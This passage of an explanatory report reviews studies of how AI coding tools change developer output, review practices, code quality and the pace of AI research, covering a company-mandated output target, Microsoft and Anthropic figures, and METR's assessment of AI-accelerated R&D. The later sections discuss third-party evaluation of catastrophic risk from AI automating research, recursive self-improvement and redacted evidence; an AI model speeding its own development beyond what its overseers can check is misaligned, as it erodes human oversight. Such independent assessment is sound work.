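The company, which the study doesn't name, sells customer support software to other businesses. It paid for Cursor and later Claude Code, with no limit on how much anyone used them. It took no part in the analysis but gave the researchers its records, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis uses the 564 developers who were active in at least three months. Of these, 451 started using AI and 113 never did, according to the tools' logs.

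He and colleagues used a difference-in-differences design. They measured how much each developer's monthly pull request count changed from its earlier level after the developer started using AI, and compared that with the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Comparing users with non-users directly would have been misleading, because the early adopters were already submitting far more pull requests than their colleagues before they had AI. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers counted months from each person's first use.

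Because the order reached everyone on the same day, the method can't separate its effect from that of anything else that changed across the company in June 2025.

### From the order to the target

Output changed little at first. Once the researchers accounted for when each person started using AI, pull requests were at most about 10% higher after the order than before it. Developers submitted about 12% more pull requests when they adopted AI, and the increase was larger for those who went on to use it heavily. The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The 246 developers who were active at both times increased their output by slightly more than the average, so new hires don't explain the rise.

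Spending grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the company's monthly Claude Code bill rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of about 1.7. Claude Code therefore cost roughly $19 per pull request in April, up from less than $2 in July. These figures exclude Cursor.

Several different numbers from the study could serve as "the effect of AI":

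| What the figure compares | Pull requests, as a multiple |
|---|---|
| Merged per engineer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.31 |
| Submitted per active developer, April 2026 against early 2025 | 2.09 |
| Gain from AI at April 2026 levels of use, after removing changes that affected everyone | 1.46 |
| Average gain since adoption, after removing changes that affected everyone | 1.22 |
| Average gain since adoption, using only people who had not yet started as the comparison | 1.14 to 1.18 (could be chance) |

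The top row shows the measure named in the order. He and colleagues treat 1.46 as their main estimate. The difference between that and the doubling comes mostly from early 2026, when output rose for everyone, including people who apparently didn't use AI. Some of that rise may be due to AI, because better models and automatic reviewers reached many people in the same months, and 36 of the 113 "never-adopters" had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as created by AI.

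He and his colleagues therefore estimate that AI multiplied the company's output by between about 1.5 and 2.09. The lower end depends on their choice of method. The method in the last row of the table gives a much smaller gain, but it probably understates the effect, because by early 2026 few people hadn't adopted AI.

The company did not assign AI at random, so all of these estimates assume that adopters' output would otherwise have changed in the same way as their colleagues' output. Adopters showed no clear upward trend in output in the months before they started using AI, which supports the assumption. Some may still have adopted AI in the same month that they decided to work differently. But the people who didn't adopt it faced the same target, so pressure from the order alone would not explain the difference between the two groups.

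### Longer hours and smaller pieces

Engineers who need to double their number of pull requests could work more or split the same work into more of them. He and his colleagues looked for signs of both.

The average developer was active on 15.2 days a month in April 2026, up from 14.1 before the order. The extra days account for at most a fifth of the total gain. Working days also got somewhat longer, which that figure doesn't include. After adopting AI, developers had about 40 more minutes between their first and last recorded activity of the day, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. These records exaggerate the change because every extra pull request adds a timestamp, even if nobody worked longer.

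The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that people weren't mainly splitting their work into smaller pull requests. But AI often writes longer code than a person would, so larger pull requests don't necessarily contain more useful work. The evidence is also weaker in the stricter comparison that removes company-wide changes, where adopting AI came with 15% more pull requests but only 6% more changed lines, and the 6% could be due to chance.

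The researchers also sorted pull requests by their titles. At April 2026 levels of AI use, new features had grown 2.1 times and bug fixes 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, so the extra work was not mainly routine upkeep. But titles are a rough guide, and the researchers had no data on which features reached customers or whether anyone wanted them.

### Where the gains were largest and smallest

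Engineers at most levels gained similar amounts from adopting AI. The estimated gain was 27% for those below senior grade and about 40% for higher grades, but the differences could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because they had been writing little code and AI let them start coding again.

The increase varied more clearly with the age of the code. Developers submitted 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones, and the 12% could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which AI slowed people down on large projects that were about ten years old on average. But the company's newer repositories also use more modern technology, so age may not be the cause.

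(The figures for grades and repositories come from the less strict version of the analysis, so they are better for comparing groups than as estimates of AI's effect.)

He and his colleagues regard their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect. This company had many new repositories, unlimited AI budgets and managers who wanted the tools to succeed. Even so, output rose little in its older code, and a company with mostly old code and a monthly cap on AI spending might see a much smaller increase.

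### Do the gains grow with practice?

He and colleagues describe the gain as building up with accumulated use. Their formula for a developer's monthly output is

log(pull requests) = *d* + *m* + 0.11 × *AI* + 0.025 × log(1 + *L*).

*d* is the developer's usual level, and *m* accounts for whatever affected everyone that month. *AI* is 1 if the developer used AI that month and 0 otherwise, and *L* is the number of lines AI had written for that developer up to the month before. The 0.11 corresponds to the 12% rise at adoption.

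For a developer with 1,000 AI-written lines, the formula gives an output of 1.33 times the old level. With 50,000 lines it gives 1.46 times. Most of the growth therefore comes with the first thousand lines, which a regular user of an agent could easily reach within a month. That matches what the researchers found when they tracked the average gain over time. It was 27% one month after adoption, 32% after three months, 27% after six and 41% after nine, and they conclude that it levels off after the first month. (A different curve, based on the square root of *L*, fits the data slightly better and puts more of the growth later.)

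Gains in output were tied much more closely to how much developers used AI than to how long ago they had adopted it. The heaviest quarter of users roughly tripled their output, average users gained between 5% and 26%, and light users gained nothing. However, heavy use may partly be a result of high output, since people who produce more code also accumulate more AI-written lines, so light users would not necessarily gain by using AI more. Models also improved while use was growing, which makes it hard to tell whether gains came from practice or from better tools.

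#### The same engineers in different weeks

Microsoft has much more data on the same question. In *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) compared weeks of work by 16,223 Microsoft engineers over most of 2025. They counted each engineer's interactions with Copilot in the code editor and controlled for time spent in the editor and in a web browser.

| Copilot interactions in a week | Pull requests, compared with the same engineer's weeks without Copilot |
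|---|---|
| 1 to 41 | 21% more |
| 42 to 164 | 39% more |
| 165 or more | 40.5% more |

An engineer might use Copilot more in a productive week. Heilman and colleagues tested for this by repeating the analysis with the Copilot features in Word, Excel and similar programs, which don't write code, and found that using them hardly predicted pull requests. An engineer's use of Copilot for coding also barely predicted how many pull requests their teammates completed, so a team-wide deadline is an unlikely explanation.

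The design has a weakness that these tests don't remove. "Interactions" include the suggestions Copilot offers unprompted as someone types. An engineer who spends 20 hours writing new code in the editor will see far more of them than one who spends 20 hours hunting for a bug, and will probably finish more pull requests too, even if Copilot is no help. The 40% could therefore be too high. But it could also be too low, because holding coding time constant hides any gain from finishing the same work in fewer hours.

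Heilman and colleagues also checked whether heavy Copilot use one week was followed by higher output the next, and found essentially no increase. If the gain came from skill that builds with practice, some of it should carry over, although the effect of a single week's practice may be too small to detect.

In a later Microsoft study, *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimated that engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI in January 2026 merged 24% more pull requests over the next four months than they otherwise would have. Most already had Copilot in their editors, so this is the gain from adding an agent. The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, so it didn't grow, and the drop could be due to chance. Individual engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used an agent on three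 days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days.

Both Microsoft studies have authors who work for a company that sells these tools, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues acknowledge. Like He and colleagues, they found that people produce more when they use AI more. None of the three studies gives strong evidence that the same amount of use raises output more after months of practice. METR's first trial also found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor. Someone who gets little from an agent in the first month may still improve by learning to use it differently, but these studies don't show that time alone will help.

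### What happened to review

By April 2026 the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer doubled. Chen and Stratton found the same bottleneck across many firms. The company dealt with it mainly by handing reviews to AI.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
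| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed automatically by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

The shares understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests before the order, there were about 310 in April 2026. On the same scale, the number that no person reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but most of the extra reviews were approvals without a comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month.

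Pull requests that did get a written comment from a person took longer to merge. In 2026, the slowest tenth took more than 73 hours from the first commit, up from about 63 before the surge. AI-labelled pull requests also spent about 20% longer in review than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. The company's overall times recovered mainly because more pull requests went without careful human review.

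AI review does not fully replace human review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than those of AI agents. The remaining human work may also fall on a few people. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found that after Copilot's introduction, the most experienced contributors to open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code, while their own code output fell by 19%.

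He and colleagues found no sign that the lighter review had let through a lot of bad code. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, authors were about 5 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests. But they were also about 5 points more likely to submit a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general, not just with repairs. These checks would catch a sudden drop in quality, but not problems that nobody had noticed yet or working code that was becoming harder to change.

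### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...". The number of pull requests is an obvious candidate for this problem, since developers can raise it by splitting one pull request into several.

Measures of AI use are even easier to inflate. AI companies bill by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes, and some employers have ranked their staff by tokens used. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes reports that Amazon employees had agents perform meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company closed in May 2026. An Amazon memo in October called counts of tokens and lines of code "deeply flawed" as measures of productivity.

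Token use was a poor guide to output even at a company with no target for it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) covers 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools. An engineer who used twice as many tokens in one week as in another made only about 10% more commits. Some of the extra tokens went into research and planning that never became a commit, so low output per token doesn't prove waste. But the small increase in commits does mean that ordering people to use more tokens is unlikely to raise output much.

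The company that ordered a doubling seems to have avoided the crude kind of gaming, judging by the size and content of its pull requests. But its monthly count lost some of its meaning without anyone having to cheat, because it didn't show a decline in review. In early 2025, a colleague had usually looked at a merged pull request. A year later, nearly a third had been seen only by the author.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review alongside any target for output. A coverage target alone would be easy to meet, since approving a change without comment takes seconds and still counts as a review.

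## Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as many lines of code per person per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but doesn't say by how much. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the extra code implies for a researcher's output. His colleagues later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the development of its models.

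### What Anthropic has measured

| When | What Anthropic measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Survey of 132 engineers | about 50% more productive with AI |
| March 2026 | Poll of 130 staff on research teams | median of 4 times as much output |
| Second quarter of 2026 | Merged lines of code per person per day | 8 times the 2024 level |

The first two results in this table are opinions from different groups of people using different models, and the third is a count of lines of code. The table therefore doesn't show productivity rising from 1.5 to 4 to 8 times its old level.

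The March poll asked staff to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview, which they had before the public did, with what they would have produced without any AI. It covered only the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. This should exclude most of the dashboards and small tools that people make only because AI lets them do it quickly, but it doesn't correct for people misjudging how long their usual work would have taken. Anthropic expects the true gain to be "somewhat lower" than fourfold, partly because METR has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

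Anthropic compares lines of code per person in 2026 with 2021–2025 in one place and with 2024 in another. The figure was flat from 2021 to 2024 and started rising in 2025, so including 2025 in the baseline would make the increase somewhat smaller.

Anthropic also attributes the eightfold rise to "the typical engineer", but Kwa points out that the figure is an average. If ten engineers started with equal output, and nine tripled theirs while the tenth multiplied it by 53, the average would also rise eightfold. The average counts everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so it could rise just because people who seldom write code stopped contributing. Kwa thinks this is unlikely to explain much of the increase.

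Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so its engineers had less reason to inflate the count than engineers with a target to meet. But some of the new code is for work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes may well have been valuable, but Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on them.

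### What eight times the code could mean for output

In July 2026 Kwa used a standard economic model to estimate how much more a researcher would achieve with eight times as much code. The model treats research output as a combination of code and everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, writing and running experiments. In its simplest form,

output multiple = *M*^β,

where *M* is the increase in code and β is the share of working time that went into coding before AI. The amount of other work stays the same.

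If coding was half of the work, each doubling of code multiplies output by the square root of 2, or about 1.41. Eight times the code is three doublings, which gives 2.83 times the output. If coding was 30% of the work, the result is 1.87, and if it was 70%, the result is 4.29.

Kwa uses one half because it is roughly the median of the values people told him were reasonable, and he says he is very unsure of it. His main conclusion, that coding agents have probably more than doubled a researcher's output at Anthropic, depends heavily on this choice. With eight times the code, the simple model gives more than a doubling only if coding was more than a third of the work. In the field study of developers that Third Bit cites, coding took about a quarter of the day, which would give a 1.68-fold increase. Researchers at an AI company may code more than that, but Anthropic hasn't published their share.

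The simple model also treats all code alike, although AI probably helps more with a throwaway chart than with code that controls an expensive training run. In another version, Kwa assumes that if AI makes low-stakes coding eight times as fast, it makes high-stakes coding only twice as fast. This lowers the estimate to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes. Kwa's best guess is about 2.5.

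### Wordy code, barely useful code and fun

These estimates assume that a line of code in 2026 does as much as a line did before AI. Kwa discusses three ways this could be wrong.

Code written with AI may take more lines to do the same job. Kwa compared pull requests from METR's first trial by the ten developers who had completed tasks both with and without AI. With AI, they added about 1.83 times as many lines, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. If the same were true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise in lines would be equivalent to only about a 4.4-fold rise in code written without AI.

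Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Anthropic's code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and then 8 times. AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that increase, and his impression is that newer models aren't much wordier. But he admits that code could become more bloated as people stop having time to read it.

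Some of the code may also do something new that hardly matters. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on one another, and redoing all of a project's statistics for a single check. The model already accounts for extra code becoming less valuable as people write more of it, so these examples lower the estimate only if there is more such code than the model predicts. Like Cunningham and Whitfill, Kwa reasons from people's choices. He argues that such code is rarely worthless, because someone thought it was worth the time it took.

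That argument relies on people choosing their tasks sensibly, but they may be writing code partly because it has become fun. Suppose a researcher used to split the day evenly between coding and other work, but now spends three-quarters of it coding because directing agents is fun. Code output has risen eightfold, but other work has halved. The simple model then gives the square root of (8 × 0.5), which is 2, instead of 2.83. If the researcher spends the extra coding time on things nobody needs, the true gain is even smaller.

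Nate Rush, a lead author of METR's first trial, thinks these problems are more serious than Kwa does. He agrees that AI could plausibly have doubled a researcher's output, but objects to concluding so much from one measure. In a comment in Kwa's note, Rush suggests that AI's code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.5 times as much real code as before.

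The simple model shows how much these assumptions matter:

| Assumption about the eightfold rise | Increase in useful code | Output if coding was 30% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every line is as useful as before | 8 | 1.87 | 2.83 | 4.29 |
| Half of the code is worthless | 4 | 1.52 | 2.00 | 2.64 |
| AI's code is 1.83 times as wordy | 4.4 | 1.56 | 2.09 | 2.81 |
| Rush's example | 2.5 | 1.32 | 1.58 | 1.90 |

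The results range from 1.3 to 4.3. Anthropic could narrow this range considerably by measuring how its staff divide their time and by comparing how many lines samples of old and new code use for the same function. Without such data, the eightfold rise is fairly good evidence that AI has increased researchers' output, but weak evidence that AI has doubled it.

### Why Kwa's elasticity differs from the GitHub study's

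Kwa also tried the constant-elasticity formula, which Demirer and colleagues used in the GitHub study to describe how extra code turns into releases. Theirs was the study that estimated an elasticity of 0.25. If coding was half of the work and code has risen eightfold, Kwa's results are:

| Elasticity | How much faster coding must have become | Share of time now spent coding | Output multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
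| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The output multiple hardly changes with the elasticity because two effects offset each other. At a low elasticity, extra code is of little use without more of the other work, so people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would leave them a lot of time for other work. At a high elasticity, code can stand in for other work, so people would spend most of the day coding and could write eight times as much with a smaller gain in speed. The two effects offset each other unusually closely when the increase is about eightfold, which Kwa calls a mathematical coincidence. The estimate is still just as sensitive to the share of time that went into coding.

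Kwa considers elasticities below 0.5 implausible because they would mean that people at Anthropic spend less than 17% of their time coding and have become more than 23 times as fast at it. By the same calculation, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that coding had become about 270 times as fast and took up 1.5% of their time. So if the two elasticities measured the same thing, either Kwa or the GitHub study would have to be badly wrong.

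But the two elasticities measure different things. The GitHub study's elasticity describes how code combines with human effort at each step toward a release, such as turning commits into pull requests, and the formula keeps that effort fixed. Kwa's elasticity describes how code combines with the other parts of a researcher's job, and the researcher can move time between them.

This makes a big difference even when the elasticity is the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, equal weights and eight times the code, the GitHub study's formula gives 1.78 times the output. In Kwa's model, the researcher's coding time also drops from 50% to 17%, which leaves 83% for other work, 1.66 times as much as before. Including that extra work raises the result to 2.75 times the original output.

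The outputs also differ, since a script that settles a research question may be very useful without ever being part of a release. Extra code could therefore help research at Anthropic a lot even if it does little for the number of releases on GitHub. But people can't always move their time as freely as Kwa's model assumes. Anthropic says code review has become a bottleneck, and a researcher with more free time can't necessarily review a colleague's specialised code.

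### Faster coding, more research and faster progress

Anthropic's eightfold figure often comes up in discussions of how fast AI is improving. Those discussions involve three different quantities: how fast someone writes code, how much research they get done, and how fast the company's models improve. A gain in one usually leads to a smaller gain in the next.

Anthropic's tests show part of the reason. In one, Claude has to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result doesn't mean real training runs would speed up as much, because the result depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

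Choosing what to do next is harder to automate. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down a wrong path, and had several models suggest a different next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better 64% of the time. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. A researcher who codes much faster still has to make many of these decisions.

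The pace of a company's AI progress also depends on computing power. A team that designs experiments three times as fast may have to wait for chips to run them. Kwa cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research:

pace of progress = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

Each term is a multiple of its earlier level. If computing power stays the same and researchers' output rises to 2.83 times its earlier level, progress is 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace through AI's help alone would require 3.52 times the research output. Tripling the computing power would make progress about 1.6 times as fast even if AI didn't help researchers.

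This may explain why Anthropic's estimate seemed low beside Kwa's. In April 2026 the company said AI's help was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa points out that researchers could still be more than twice as productive. He can't check this explanation because Anthropic hasn't published its method. The exponents are also only Greenblatt's estimate, and different ones would change the result.

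### METR's criticism of an earlier staff survey

Anthropic also cited a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, to support its claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence either way. Besides the problems already mentioned with the small sample, framing and coarse answer options, METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

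METR also objected that the report dealt with AI taking over research completely and missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before then. It said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only the report's evidence to go on. It agreed in the end because later evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do this kind of work by itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the original argument relied heavily on evidence that wasn't public, including the survey itself, so readers could not fully check it.

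These criticisms are about an earlier survey, not the March poll of 130 people that produced the fourfold estimate. But METR also said its own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions, and that difficulty applies to the March poll too. Besides better surveys, METR recommended that Anthropic report other kinds of evidence that would show a change sooner.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

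METR was then able to examine other kinds of evidence. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees worked in Anthropic's offices on its equipment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the dates as August 12 to October 29 and their combined time as about two and a half full-time jobs. Anthropic didn't pay METR but gave it free use of its AI, mostly for analysing data.

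The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on training, computing power and the test scores of unreleased models. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to those models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

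The interval doesn't cover all of the uncertainty, because the result also depends on how METR does the analysis. Other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from other companies gave 1.4, which METR says may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Unreleased models matter a lot to the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the latest internal models. With public models alone, he thinks someone could still argue that there was one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. ("RSI" in his title stands for recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI.)

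Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI's help. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80% of it to AI. It thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. If progress is twice as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. That is close to the 1.77 from Kwa's simple model and Greenblatt's formula, but both numbers are rough and cover different months. Kwa's also leaves out help with work other than coding, so the match could easily be a coincidence.

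#### What Anthropic redacted

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Anthropic said the information was confidential and could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that there were redactions.

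Mowshowitz takes this to mean that the hidden case is stronger than the public one. That may be true, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is especially hard to evaluate because, according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

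In August 2026 Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes what METR found in the private version of that report. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators.

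The public statement was true of the central estimate, but many readers would have taken it to mean a figure well below 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

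METR's figures describe the improvement of models at a company whose staff can use new models before anyone else, and where much of the work is research. None of them is an estimate of how much faster a programmer works with AI. A small software firm could buy the same tools and see a quite different change in its output.

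## Later costs: defects, maintenance and learning

Most studies of AI-assisted programming measure work only until a pull request merges, but developers may go on changing the code for years. If AI-written code breaks more often or is harder to change, they will lose some of the time they saved. They may also learn less from work that AI does for them.

### Technical debt

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of technical debt as choices that are "expedient in the short term" but make later changes more difficult. Suppose a developer adding the export button to the budgeting program copies the code that totals a month's spending instead of reusing the original. The button works and the change is merged. A year later, someone who adds a second currency has to change the calculation in two places. If they miss one, the exported spreadsheet and the screen will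 show different totals.

Whether the debt cancels the time saved depends on how often the code changes and how much longer each change takes. Suppose a feature takes ten hours to write by hand and seven with AI, and each later change takes three hours if the code is easy to work with. If changes to the AI-written version take 20% longer, each one takes an extra 36 minutes and the saving is gone after five changes. If they take 5% longer, the saving lasts for 20 changes. A study that ends at the merge would measure a three-hour saving in both cases. That figure would be accurate for a script that nobody ever changes, but too high for code that later takes longer to change.

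### Open-source projects that adopted Cursor

He, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, followed open-source projects for months after they adopted Cursor. (Hao He also led the study of the company that ordered a doubling of output.) The researchers searched GitHub for files containing instructions for Cursor and kept the 806 projects with at least ten stars from users. A typical project had three contributors. For comparison, they chose 1,380 projects that had not adopted Cursor but, judging by their recent activity, seemed about equally likely to do so.

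They used a difference-in-differences design with monthly data from January 2024 to August 2025. They measured quality with SonarQube, which examines code without running it. It flags possible faults, some of them false alarms, and scores how hard the code is to understand.

| Measure | Average change after adopting Cursor |
|---|---|
| Lines added per month | +29% |
| Commits per month | +3% (could be chance) |
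| Warnings | +30% |
| Complexity | +42% |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7% (could be chance) |

Projects added three to five times as many lines of code in the first month. That gain had disappeared after two months, but the extra warnings and complexity remained.

Technical debt may have slowed the projects down. In a second analysis, He and colleagues found that projects added less code in the month after their complexity or warnings rose. But by their estimate, complexity would have had to rise by about 300% to cancel the effect of Cursor, so a 42% rise can't fully explain the slowdown. They suspect many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, became frustrated and gave it up. Output stayed higher in months when developers were still editing Cursor's instruction files, which fits this explanation, although developers may edit those files mainly when they are busy.

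Much of the rise in warnings and complexity came from the projects having more code. Once the second analysis accounted for size, Cursor had no clear effect on warnings, but complexity was still 9% higher. The 9% is therefore a better guide to how much harder the code itself was to understand. A larger program is still more work to maintain, but some of the extra code is presumably useful.

Most of these projects adopted Cursor between August 2024 and March 2025, and Cursor's agent became the default only in February 2025. Some developers in both groups probably used Copilot or ChatGPT as well, so the study compares Cursor with ordinary practice at the time, which already included some AI.

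### Giving the code to another developer

Borg and colleagues tested maintenance directly, in an experiment that began in late 2024. Volunteers, nearly all professional developers, added a feature to a small recipe-finding web application. They worked with or without AI, largely according to their preference. The researchers then randomly assigned the resulting code to 75 other developers, who had to add another feature without AI.

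| Result for the second developers | Code first extended with AI | Code first extended without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Average quality score, from 1 to 10 | 8.49 | 8.44 |
| Median share of lines covered by tests | 70% | 70% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. If anything, the AI-assisted code took less time to extend, but the interval for the difference runs from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more. The experiment can't rule out that such code takes about a fifth longer to change. In the earlier example, a slowdown of that size cancelled the time saved after five changes. Borg and colleagues had wanted 128 developers for this phase. About half of all participants took breaks, so many of the times are their own estimates.

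The quality score comes from CodeScene, the company where Borg works. That is a reason for some caution about the score, but it doesn't affect the times.

The results of this experiment and the Cursor study may be compatible. Borg and colleagues gave everyone the same features to build, whereas the open-source projects could use Cursor to build more. A larger codebase takes more work to maintain, even if each line is no harder to change.

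In the first phase, the median AI user added fewer lines than the median developer without AI. However, four AI users each added more than 2,000 lines, while nobody working without AI added more than 660. One of the four added 10,788, about 90% of them comments, tests and a large library of ready-made code. That version earned the second-highest quality score of the phase, so adding many lines evidently doesn't in itself lower the score.

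The application started with only about 2,500 lines, and developers made just one further change to each version they received. Technical debt that builds up over many changes to a large program would not have had time to appear.

### Does good engineering protect a team?

Two much larger sources disagree about whether well-run teams can avoid these problems. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI is an "amplifier" that strengthens strong organisations and worsens the problems of struggling ones.

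Faros' *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) disputes this, using two years of telemetry from 22,000 developers. It compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use.

| Measure | Change from low to high AI use |
|---|---|
| Large features completed per developer | +66% |
| Pull requests merged per developer | +16% |
| Bugs per developer | +54% |
| Bugs per pull request | +29% |
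| Incidents per month | +58% |
| Incidents per pull request | +243% |

Incidents are failures in live software, such as outages. Faros reports that teams with strong engineering practices before adopting AI saw the same decline in quality as other teams.

The incident figures are inconsistent. If a team of constant size merged 16% more pull requests and had 58% more incidents, incidents per pull request would rise by 36%, not the reported 243%. Perhaps the figures come from different teams, or a few teams that started with hardly any incidents had enormous percentage increases. In any case, the claim that incidents per pull request have more than tripled needs more support. The bug figures are roughly consistent.

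A bigger problem is that Faros has no comparison group. AI use generally grew over the two years, so a company that gained customers or began recording incidents more carefully would show incidents rising along with AI use. Faros published only measures that had a statistically significant correlation with AI use, so any quality measure that stayed flat would be missing. Pull requests also became 51% larger, and Faros has not yet checked whether their size explains the extra bugs. Chen and Stratton, who had a comparison group, found no significant change in bug reports per developer, although reviews took longer.

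Faros objects that DORA's surveys record how developers feel, and that developers may feel productive long before they notice the damage. METR's first trial is a good reason to take this seriously. Cheerful respondents may also rate both their team's practices and its results highly, which would make good practices look more effective than they are. But surveys can cover things that telemetry misses, such as whether a team has clear priorities. None of Faros' seven sets of findings gives separate figures for strong and weak teams, so readers can't check its claim that good practices offer no protection.

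The disagreement is also narrower than it looks. According to Watts's summary in *State of DevOps 2025*, DORA also warns that AI brings new fragility and that teams can become less stable if they neglect quality. A strong team could have more incidents than before and still have far fewer than a weak one.

Both organisations have a commercial interest in how people interpret these results. Google sells AI coding tools, as do GitHub and GitLab, which *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (Kim and Harvey, 2025) lists among DORA's research partners. Google Cloud (2025) announced DORA's findings on a page that also promotes its Gemini products. Sellers of AI benefit if people blame disappointing results on weak teams. Faros sells analysis of engineering telemetry, so it benefits if companies distrust surveys and worry about hidden failures. These interests don't make either result wrong,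 but neither organisation is a neutral judge of the other's method.

Secondhand accounts sometimes confuse DORA's findings with those of Faros. Insoftex's *The State of Engineering Teams in 2026* credits DORA with finding that daily AI users merge 98% more pull requests, but Faros reports that figure as its own result from 2025. Someone who read both could think that two separate studies had found the same thing.

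### Learning a new library

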